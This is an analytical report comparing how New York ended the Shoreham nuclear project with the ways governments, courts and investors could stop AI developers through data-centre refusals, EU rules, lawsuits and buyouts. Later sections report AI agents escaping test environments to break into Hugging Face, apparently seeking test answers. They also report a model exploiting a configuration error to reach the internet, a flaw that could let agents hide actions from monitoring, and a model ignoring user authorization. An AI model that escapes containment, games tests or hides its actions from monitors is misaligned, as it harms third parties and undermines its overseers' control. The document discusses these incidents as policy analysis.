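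Montealegre and Keil studied the automated baggage system at Denver's new airport and divided the exit into four phases. *Managing information technology project escalation and de-escalation* (Pan, Pan and Newman, 2009) lists these as recognizing the problem, re-examining the current course, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. Denver's alternative was a simple one, a conventional backup system that Mayor Wellington Webb ordered in August 1994, according to a newspaper report cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*. Webb ran the city that owned the airport, so the order came from someone above the project.

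LILCO's exit fits only the later phases well. The company never publicly accepted that Shoreham was a failure, and it later won the full-power licence. New York supplied the alternative and made it worth taking. An owner can therefore abandon a project it still believes in if someone else offers it good enough terms to leave.

Pan and colleagues doubt that the four phases fit every project. They followed a computing project at a British utility that ran out of control, recovered, and was still abandoned after demand suddenly fell. The trigger came from outside the project, as it did at Shoreham. Together, these studies suggest that exits usually begin with an outside shock or with someone in authority who is not running the project, though none measures how often each happens.

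Software projects resemble reactor projects in that both are complex and their managers find it hard to judge how much work remains. *Cutting Your Losses* describes a Californian child-support system whose expected cost rose from $75.5 million to $260 million within about three years. But a company can often keep part of a software project or return to its old system. *Cutting Your Losses* therefore counts redirecting a project, as well as abandoning it, as de-escalation. Shoreham had little room for compromise, because a reactor either supplies power or doesn't, and LIPA found no immediate use for a gas-fired plant on the site.

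Software projects also rarely need a federal licence, an evacuation plan or a state's permission to charge the public. These studies are therefore more useful for explaining why LILCO's managers did not stop in the 1970s than why they agreed to stop in 1989.

### Which pressures were necessary at Shoreham

Shoreham's opponents almost certainly could not have closed it without the support of the New York officials who controlled LILCO's income. The main evidence is Seabrook, which opened with its state's support despite similar protests, a similar refusal to plan for emergencies and a worse financial crisis. If New York's governor and the PSC had wanted Shoreham to run, it would very probably have opened after April 1989, whatever Suffolk County did.

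The $4.2 billion payment was probably necessary too, at least for a closure in 1989. LILCO had refused three takeover bids and was weeks away from a full-power licence. Without the payment, its directors would have had little to lose by opening the plant and fighting the state over rates. New York might still have forced LILCO out eventually, but an operating reactor would have been harder to close.

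LILCO's financial weakness was probably necessary as well, though this is less certain. A richer company could have waited longer and gone to court over its rates. PSNH's bankruptcy shows that financial weakness alone does not close a reactor, because a state or another utility can rescue the owner and keep the plant. At Shoreham, the three conditions were enough only in combination: LILCO needed money, New York controlled whether it could collect that money from customers, and the state would let it do so only if the plant closed.

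The refusal to plan an evacuation was more likely than not necessary for Shoreham's closure, but only because it delayed the licence until the state had a law for closing the plant. Public opposition also mattered indirectly, through its influence on elected officials.

The threat of takeover is the hardest factor to judge. It pushed LILCO's managers towards a settlement that kept the company independent, and LIPA gave the state a body that could own and dismantle the reactor. But the PSC could have pressed LILCO hard without any bid for its shares, and the legislature could have created a body to take over only the plant. There is about an even chance that New York could have reached the same settlement without threatening to buy the whole company.

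## Whether local and state governments could stop an AI project by refusing land or power

New York could close Shoreham because LILCO had one plant, in one place, and needed one state's permission to charge customers for it. AI developers also need permission to build the data centres where they train and run their models. These centres require land, cooling water and a great deal of electricity. Cities and counties control the use of the land, and states regulate much of the electricity supply. Whether these powers give them the same kind of control over AI projects that New York had over LILCO has to be inferred, but by December 2026 there had been enough disputes over data centres to test the idea.

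### What a locality can refuse

Training a large model and running it for millions of users both take a great deal of computing power (Rockefeller Institute, 2026), so a developer that wants to grow needs new sites or space in somebody else's. In January 2026, American data centres had a total capacity of just under 15 gigawatts (GW), and companies had filed plans for just over 150 GW more (EnergyNow, 2026). For comparison, Shoreham would have supplied 0.82 GW.

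The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) calls the resulting market "power-plus-permission", because a developer choosing a site must now consider local politics as well as access to electricity. It counted more than 300 bills on data centres in over 30 states. The Center on Global Energy Policy reported about 190 in the first 11 months of 2025, roughly nine times as many as in 2024, and more than two dozen of those became law. The AI Now Institute's list of state measures for campaigners begins with a statewide or regional moratorium. The institute argues that a data centre's effects spread well beyond the county that approves it.

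Public opinion has also turned against having data centres nearby. In an August 2026 poll, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been about evenly split. Opposition to Shoreham took years to reach a similar level on Long Island. The questions were different, though, and a person can object to a data centre next door without objecting to AI. Many of these opponents might be satisfied if the developer built elsewhere.

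### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organizations have published 2026 counts of data center projects that faced local opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate and energy news site, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) summarises its results. Relae also counts cancellations that it attributes to the community, as McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports.

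| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | At least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 projects, $64 billion |

For July to September, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Developers rarely drop a project for only one reason, so the totals depend heavily on how readily each counter attributes a cancellation to local opposition. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven and stopped another four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The 11 official refusals are the strongest evidence that localities can stop a data centre, because a developer that withdraws may also have been short of electricity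 or tenants.

The dollar totals could be too low or too high. Heatmap Pro considers its total an undercount because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, and the total also leaves out some of the projects that state moratoria have stalled. But developers sometimes propose the same project in several places, which could inflate the totals. If a company applies in three counties and intends to build in only one, it loses very little when two of the proposals are cancelled.

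Heatmap Pro's data also suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. That is a high rate, even allowing for some that would have failed anyway. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. The $260 billion in cancelled projects would have been spent over several years, so it is a smaller share of the industry's spending than a direct comparison implies.

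### Bans, moratoria and electricity bills

In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. Unlike New York when it closed Shoreham, the city did not have to buy anything or find an argument that would survive federal pre-emption, because no federal agency licenses data centres as the NRC licenses reactors. However, the ban applies only within the city, so a developer can apply to another one.

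A statewide moratorium covers much more land but is harder to enact. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In New York, Governor Hochul imposed a pause in July through Executive Order 62, which the law firm Jones Day (2026) presents as part of a shift in both parties from courting data centres to restricting them. In September the board of Loudoun County in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, voted to stop taking new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

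New Mexico's politicians changed their minds about a data center moratorium within months. When four Democratic legislators proposed one in July 2026, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and lawmakers were drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months. The main cause of the change was Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in Santa Teresa for the cloud company Oracle and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

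Representative Nathan Small, one of the moratorium's new supporters, was an early backer of Jupiter. Suffolk County's legislature similarly supported Shoreham before turning against it. But Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed the moratorium, worries that supporters who once backed such projects will weaken the rules that follow it. The proposals concern new projects, so they probably wouldn't affect Jupiter.

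Electricity bills are one of the main grievances. "It doesn't go to the developer," a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of the cost of grid improvements (Fortune, 2026). "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." There is some support for her complaint in the market run by PJM Interconnection, the largest wholesale power market in the country. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and its auction for 2027–28 was the first to fall short of its reliability target. PJM's independent monitor named data centre growth as the primary reason (Maize, *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*). Scarce capacity usually raises prices for everyone on the grid.

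Politicians of both parties have responded by trying to make developers pay. President Trump said in January 2026 that data centres must "pay their own way", and 13 governors then joined federal officials in pressing PJM to change its charges, S&P Global reports. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect ratepayers. Such laws make data centres more expensive but do not forbid them, and may help developers by removing one of the best reasons to oppose their projects.

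A utility commission has much less power over an AI developer than the PSC had over LILCO. The PSC controlled LILCO's income, but a commission that regulates a data centre's electricity only sets the price of something the developer buys. It can raise that cost, but the developer's revenue comes from users all over the world, whom no state commission regulates.

### The Texas pause

The largest test so far took place in Texas, where companies plan to build a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott had courted the industry for years. On 3 August 2026, he directed the Public Utility Commission of Texas and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. He told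 them to let none proceed until they had finished.

ERCOT was considering requests for 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid's record demand was 91 GW. Thomas Gleeson, the utility commission's chairman, had said in June that nobody expected companies to build all the projects behind these requests. The audit covered each project's owners, public subsidies, electricity, water and effects on neighbours.

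The legal basis was thin. Abbott cited no law that allows a governor to halt data centres. In his letter, he pointed out that some of them had failed to answer a survey of their power and water use, which the commission runs under the state's budget act, as POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) explains. He then told regulators to refuse a connection to any project that broke existing rules. A 2025 statute, Senate Bill 6, already required the largest projects to prove they controlled a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

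To carry out the order, ERCOT had to ask the commission to excuse it from its own deadlines for "good cause", according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. ERCOT also said that no data centre could begin drawing power until it had verified the project. The law firm Gibson Dunn said in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that this was not a moratorium on development, but for companies waiting to connect, it had much the same effect while it lasted.

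People who wanted opposite outcomes criticised the order on similar grounds. *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions*, by the free-market group Texas Policy Research, argues that such decisions belong to the legislature. According to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*, Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, which wants tighter control of data centres, called the governor's directive "very flimsy" and said he should have called a special session if he wanted real regulation. Gleeson had told Abbott in July that fuller regulation would need new legislation (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

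The order does not explicitly exempt sites with their own power, though many accounts treat them as exempt. It applies to projects "advancing through ERCOT's interconnection process", which a data centre that never connects to the grid does not go through. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) concluded that such sites might escape the order, as might those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. Morrison Foerster (2026) considered both points unsettled. Within a day of the order, lawyers were suggesting in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) that developers in a hurry consider ways to start operating without ERCOT.

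A site that makes its own electricity usually burns gas, and for that it needs an air permit. On 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects as well, which closed much of the loophole for sites that generate their own power. But *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a campaigners' report that within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits. After campaigners found that some construction permits were also getting through, the agency said it had suspended them, and it made applicants file on paper so that staff could check each application.

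On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium. Thirteen days later the environmental agency resumed issuing permits. It said ERCOT had finished collecting information, and 93 per cent of 465 projects had replied, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* described the audit as complete, but ERCOT told ABC13 it would not be finished until 10 December. The utility commission planned to discuss the findings a week later.

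The first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its base in Cameron County. Local activists had protested that the project would use up water and raise energy bills, but the state cleared it less than two months after the governor had ordered a freeze. The investment is larger than Shoreham's final cost, which was about $17 billion in today's prices.

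Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She can probably extend the pause on her own authority, but ending tax breaks and giving communities a say will require the support of the state senate, which Republicans still control, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports her saying that she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. A majority of senators have put their names to a bill on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax abatements, which would take effect in September 2027. Companies that met the bill's conditions could go on building data centres in Texas.

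### Why a developer can often go elsewhere

A developer that has only applied for a data centre has far less to lose than LILCO did. To join ERCOT's first batch of grid studies, most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW campus. Under draft rules, a project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs to date and forfeit 80 per cent of its remaining security. The campus would forfeit up to $40 million, about 1 per cent of the $4 billion average for the projects in Relae's count.

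The developer also needs only some places to agree. According to EnergyNow, 24 states have at least 1 GW of new capacity planned or under construction. If a developer needed five new campuses and each proposal had a 50 per cent chance of surviving local opposition, it would have to propose about ten. At 20 per cent, it would have to propose about 25, which would take longer and cost more but still yield five campuses.

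Oracle's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows why some places agree to host AI projects. Oracle has said the campus will bring 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, even after a tax abatement. Another estimate is that only about 100 people will be needed to run it, and local rents have risen by nearly 50 per cent. But the city has already gained some revenue, with sales-tax receipts running 34 per cent ahead of the previous year.

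The pause did little to slow Abilene. By September Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, with a capacity of 618 MW, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Eight buildings of that size would use about 824 MW, almost exactly what Shoreham would have produced. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause, although Oracle has not confirmed this. Kern observes that the Texas projects now being built have their own power and a customer, and he mentions a plant that the oil company Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without using the grid.

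Developers have other ways around a refusal. They can rent computing from companies that already have it, as OpenAI does from Oracle, or adapt existing buildings. Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, was considering converting warehouses in Texas. Developers can also go abroad, where American states and counties have no authority, though a foreign site also needs land, power and someone's consent.

All of this assumes that developers refused in one place can build in another, which protects them well against a county or a single state but much less against many states acting together. Opposition to Shoreham was intense on Long Island and much weaker elsewhere, but most Americans now say they would oppose a data centre near them. If Texas, Virginia, New York and New Mexico all refused data centres for several years, the remaining states would face more applications and probably more opposition, and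 their grids could not supply all the projects at once. Developers could not fully solve this by generating their own power, because a state that can refuse an air permit can stop a gas plant as well as a grid connection.

### A building, a company and a trained model

Localities can stop a building from going up if they act before the developer has its permits, but their position is much weaker after that. New York closed a finished reactor only by compensating its owner, LILCO, and a state that wanted to close a working data centre would probably have to offer its owner something too.

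Slowing a company is harder but possible. Computing capacity limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it, so a year's delay at a major site could set back a developer that could not find capacity elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledged in its filings for a stock-market listing that "delays or failures" in supplying its data centres could significantly affect it, according to TechRadar's *'I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas'*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is weak evidence that the harm is likely. A delay would hurt some developers more than others, and those with finished campuses might even gain from a moratorium that kept rivals from building.

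Refusing land or power could not by itself stop a model that a developer has already trained. The model is a set of files, which the company can copy to any data centre with suitable computers, so it could still be used after the building where it was trained had closed. Shoreham, by contrast, could supply power only while its reactor ran. A shortage of computing could make the model slower or more expensive to use and delay its successor. But to shut the model down this way, governments would have to cut off every site that had both a copy and the machines to run it, including sites abroad.

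## Whether regulators, courts or investors could stop an AI developer

Refusing land or power can stop a data centre, but New York stopped LILCO by controlling the company's money. An AI developer faces some of the pressures LILCO faced, mostly in weaker forms. The table shows these pressures as of early December 2026.

| Pressure on LILCO | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer | Who holds it | Use so far |
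|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licence | Power to restrict a model's sale in the European Union | European Commission | Requests for information |
| Control of cost recovery | None | Nobody | None |
| Liability | Suits over consumer harm and unsafe testing | State attorneys general, private plaintiffs, a federal consumer agency | At least ten state suits, undecided |
| Credit | Refusal to supply new capital | Investors and lenders | Developers still raising very large sums |
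| Takeover | Purchase or seizure under a new law | Congress | None |
| Paid exit | Compensation for ending a project | Congress | None |

### No licence to withhold

An American developer needs no licence to train an AI model or sell access to it. At Shoreham, the NRC could keep the reactor shut by withholding approval, which gave opponents years of extra time. An authority that wants to stop an AI model has to take action against it, and usually must first show that the company broke a rule.

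The European Union comes closest to having a licensing body. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

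The Commission first had reason to use these powers after an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

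Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market. Even on this reading, the Commission could punish an escape but not forbid the training that produced the model. OpenAI might also argue that the attack took place before the Commission gained the power to fine.

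The European Commission has moved cautiously. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. On 6 November it asked more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

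Punto Informatico calls this an investigation, but Virkkunen described an investigation as a step the Commission could still take. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions on 24 November, along with campaigners' calls for full enforcement.

The EU is willing to ban some AI products. Since 2 December, it has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies that violate the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover. But a developer can comply by blocking such images and continue the rest of its business.

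### What a European fine would cost

In May 2026 Anthropic said its annual revenue run rate was $47 billion. A fine of 3 per cent of that would be about $1.4 billion, the amount the PSC disallowed in 1985. That was a quarter of what Shoreham had cost LILCO, but it would be only about 11 days of Anthropic's revenue.

The fine is even smaller relative to the money that developers raise. Companies in California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The fine would be less than 1 per cent of that half.

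Even this comparison overstates the fine relative to the disallowance. American prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the disallowance would be about $4.2 billion today. The $47 billion is also a run rate, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, whereas the EU bases its fines on the previous financial year's turnover. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that turnover would be much lower.

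Losing the European market would cost a developer far more than the fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, for example, exclusion would cost it $9.4 billion a year, nearly seven times as much. A developer would probably change how it tests its models or admit more outside inspectors to avoid that. But if Anthropic refused, it would still have the other four-fifths of its revenue, so the threat is better suited to changing a developer's conduct than to ending its work.

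### State laws and the effort to displace them

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers directly, but mainly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the roughly $1.4 billion LILCO lost in the disallowance. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

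President Trump's administration has tried to stop states from going further. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a state law such as Colorado's.

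Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Shoreham cases support his argument, because federal control of radiation safety rested on an act of Congress, and Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

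The administration has had some success without such a law. Musk's AI company and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it unanimously. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia won a senate seat that year and plans to try again.

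Congress could override the state laws but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June 2026 with a three-year freeze. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, published changes that would let stricter state laws survive. The changes were a setback for the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

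Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe, which would be much closer to the NRC's power over reactors.

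Trump can veto such a law until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. With the reported majorities, supporters would need to win over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Requiring a federal licence might not help opponents, as the NRC's decision to license Shoreham showed. If Congress created a similar agency for AI and barred states from adding stricter rules, a developer could use its federal approval as a defence against the states, and opponents would depend on how strict that one agency chose to be.

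For now, the administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that day that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulatory. A company that broke its commitments would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord itself.

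### The FTC inquiry and the lawsuits

One day after the accord, news emerged that the FTC was investigating the same industry. By mid-October the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks.

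The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it has made companies give up AI models. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had built with users' photographs. An order to delete a frontier model would stop that model more completely than any refusal of land or power. But the FTC would have to connect the model to unlawful conduct, whereas the inquiry concerns how the companies tested and described their products. The FTC's chairman also serves an administration that opposes slowing the industry.

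The states have gone further than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of calling ChatGPT safe while it encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and collected children's data. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers.

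The eight states suing OpenAI are modeling their case on the litigation over teenagers and social media, which won $942 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that 42 attorneys general joined the action against Meta in 2023. Meta is still in business, and a payment of that size would not stop OpenAI either. OpenAI can also address many of the complaints by changing its product. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger parental controls.

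California's suit, filed on 16 November, deals more directly with how the models are developed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that such testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

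OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the problem is general, the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless is weaker, and a ruling against OpenAI would probably affect its rivals too.

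The penalties California seeks could be trivial or very large, depending on what a court counts as a violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If each loss of control were one violation by both named OpenAI defendants, the total would be about $400,000. Reaching $1.4 billion would take 280,000 violations. That is possible only if the court counts something far more common, such as each customer whom OpenAI misled.

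California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, but a court order about testing could matter more than any payment. For example, if a judge barred OpenAI from testing its most capable models without verified isolation, the company might have to stop some training until it complied. A court would probably set conditions for testing rather than ban it, because the state's complaint is about missing safeguards. OpenAI could also appeal, which might take years.

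The racketeering suit hurt LILCO so badly because the possible damages exceeded what the company could pay. OpenAI would probably have to face claims of many tens of billions of dollars before its investors felt a similar fear. The suits against it could still reach that total if courts find that its models caused large losses, and a single serious accident could lead to much larger claims.

California also has a financial reason to be careful about restricting AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. New York's leaders had no such stake in Shoreham, and Suffolk County politicians gained votes by opposing it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, but a state that depends on the industry's taxes may prefer to make AI companies safer without shrinking them.

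### Investors, a takeover and a paid exit

No regulator can refuse an AI developer a rate increase, as the PSC refused LILCO, and the developer has no captive customers who must repay its investment if a model fails. Investors therefore bear the risk and have some of the power that the PSC had.

Suppose a developer earns $47 billion a year and spends $70 billion, so it needs $23 billion a year from outside. If investors refused to provide it, the developer would have to cut its spending by about a third, which would delay new models but leave a large company with plenty of computing power. A developer with little revenue would be in much more danger, because it could pay for almost nothing while it looked for new money.

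Judging by the sums they supplied, investors did not withhold money over safety concerns in 2026. If they do stop funding a developer, the most likely reason is an ordinary one, such as disappointing revenue. Regulators could still influence investors indirectly, because an order that closed a large market would lower the profits investors expect. LILCO's lenders reacted to the state's laws in much the same way.

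Investors could slow an AI developer by refusing to fund it, but the federal government might take the developer's side. It backed Shoreham after Suffolk County and New York State refused to take part in emergency planning. In November 1988, President Reagan signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to help plan for nuclear emergencies where state and local governments would not, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the plant a full-power licence in April 1989. Shoreham still never operated commercially, because its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, agreed to transfer it to the state for closure in a settlement that included rate increases. An administration that wanted a leading AI developer to succeed would probably not help outsiders cut off its funding, but Shoreham shows that federal support does not guarantee a project's survival.

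A government could try to buy or seize a developer, as New York tried to do with LILCO, but it would probably cost far more. PSC analysts expected LIPA to issue at least $8 billion in bonds, or about $24 billion after tripling for inflation. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, nearly 60 times as much. No state could easily raise that. Congress could, but the government might get less than it expected, because researchers who understand how to build a model can resign and join a competitor.

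A $1.4 trillion payment to stop an AI project is harder to dismiss than it first seems. Spread over all American households, it would come to about $10,500 each. LILCO's roughly one million customers took on $4.2 billion in 1989 to close Shoreham, or about $4,200 each, which is around $11,000 in today's money. However, they paid it over decades through bills they could not avoid, and most of it covered money already spent.

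Paying a developer to stop also creates a problem that did not arise at Shoreham, where nobody was going to build another reactor nearby to replace the one LILCO gave up. If the government paid OpenAI to abandon a model, its rivals would gain customers and could build the same thing. Other companies might start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop. The government would have to buy out the whole industry or forbid the other companies from continuing, and if it could forbid such projects, it would have less need to pay anyone.

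### The pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped work several times in 2026 without being ordered to. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

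OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It did not publish *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which explains its new approach to containment, until 23 October.

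Outsiders influenced these decisions. Hugging Face discovered the July attack and told OpenAI. Without that warning, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice and might not have paused in August. The publicity also made another escape more damaging, and the company must have expected investigations and lawsuits.

But OpenAI decided when to pause, what to include and when to start again. The FTC's demands for documents, the eight states' suits and California's suit all came after it had resumed training, so they cannot have forced the September pause. The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits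 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The NRC, by contrast, made LILCO repeat its emergency exercise before granting the full-power licence.

The pauses also cost little money. An interruption of 11 days, or even several weeks, is short for a company that spends months on a model, and OpenAI could still earn money from the models it had already released. LILCO had nothing to sell from Shoreham during its 45-month wait for a full-power licence.

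OpenAI made a more costly choice when it shelved the public release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorized during internal tests. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will hold back a finished product for safety reasons. The decision may also have been good business, since a model that ignores its instructions could harm customers and lead to more lawsuits. OpenAI also kept the model and could fix it and release it later, or use what it had learned in the next one, whereas LILCO handed its reactor to a public body that had to dismantle it.

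### The case that outsiders can stop an AI project

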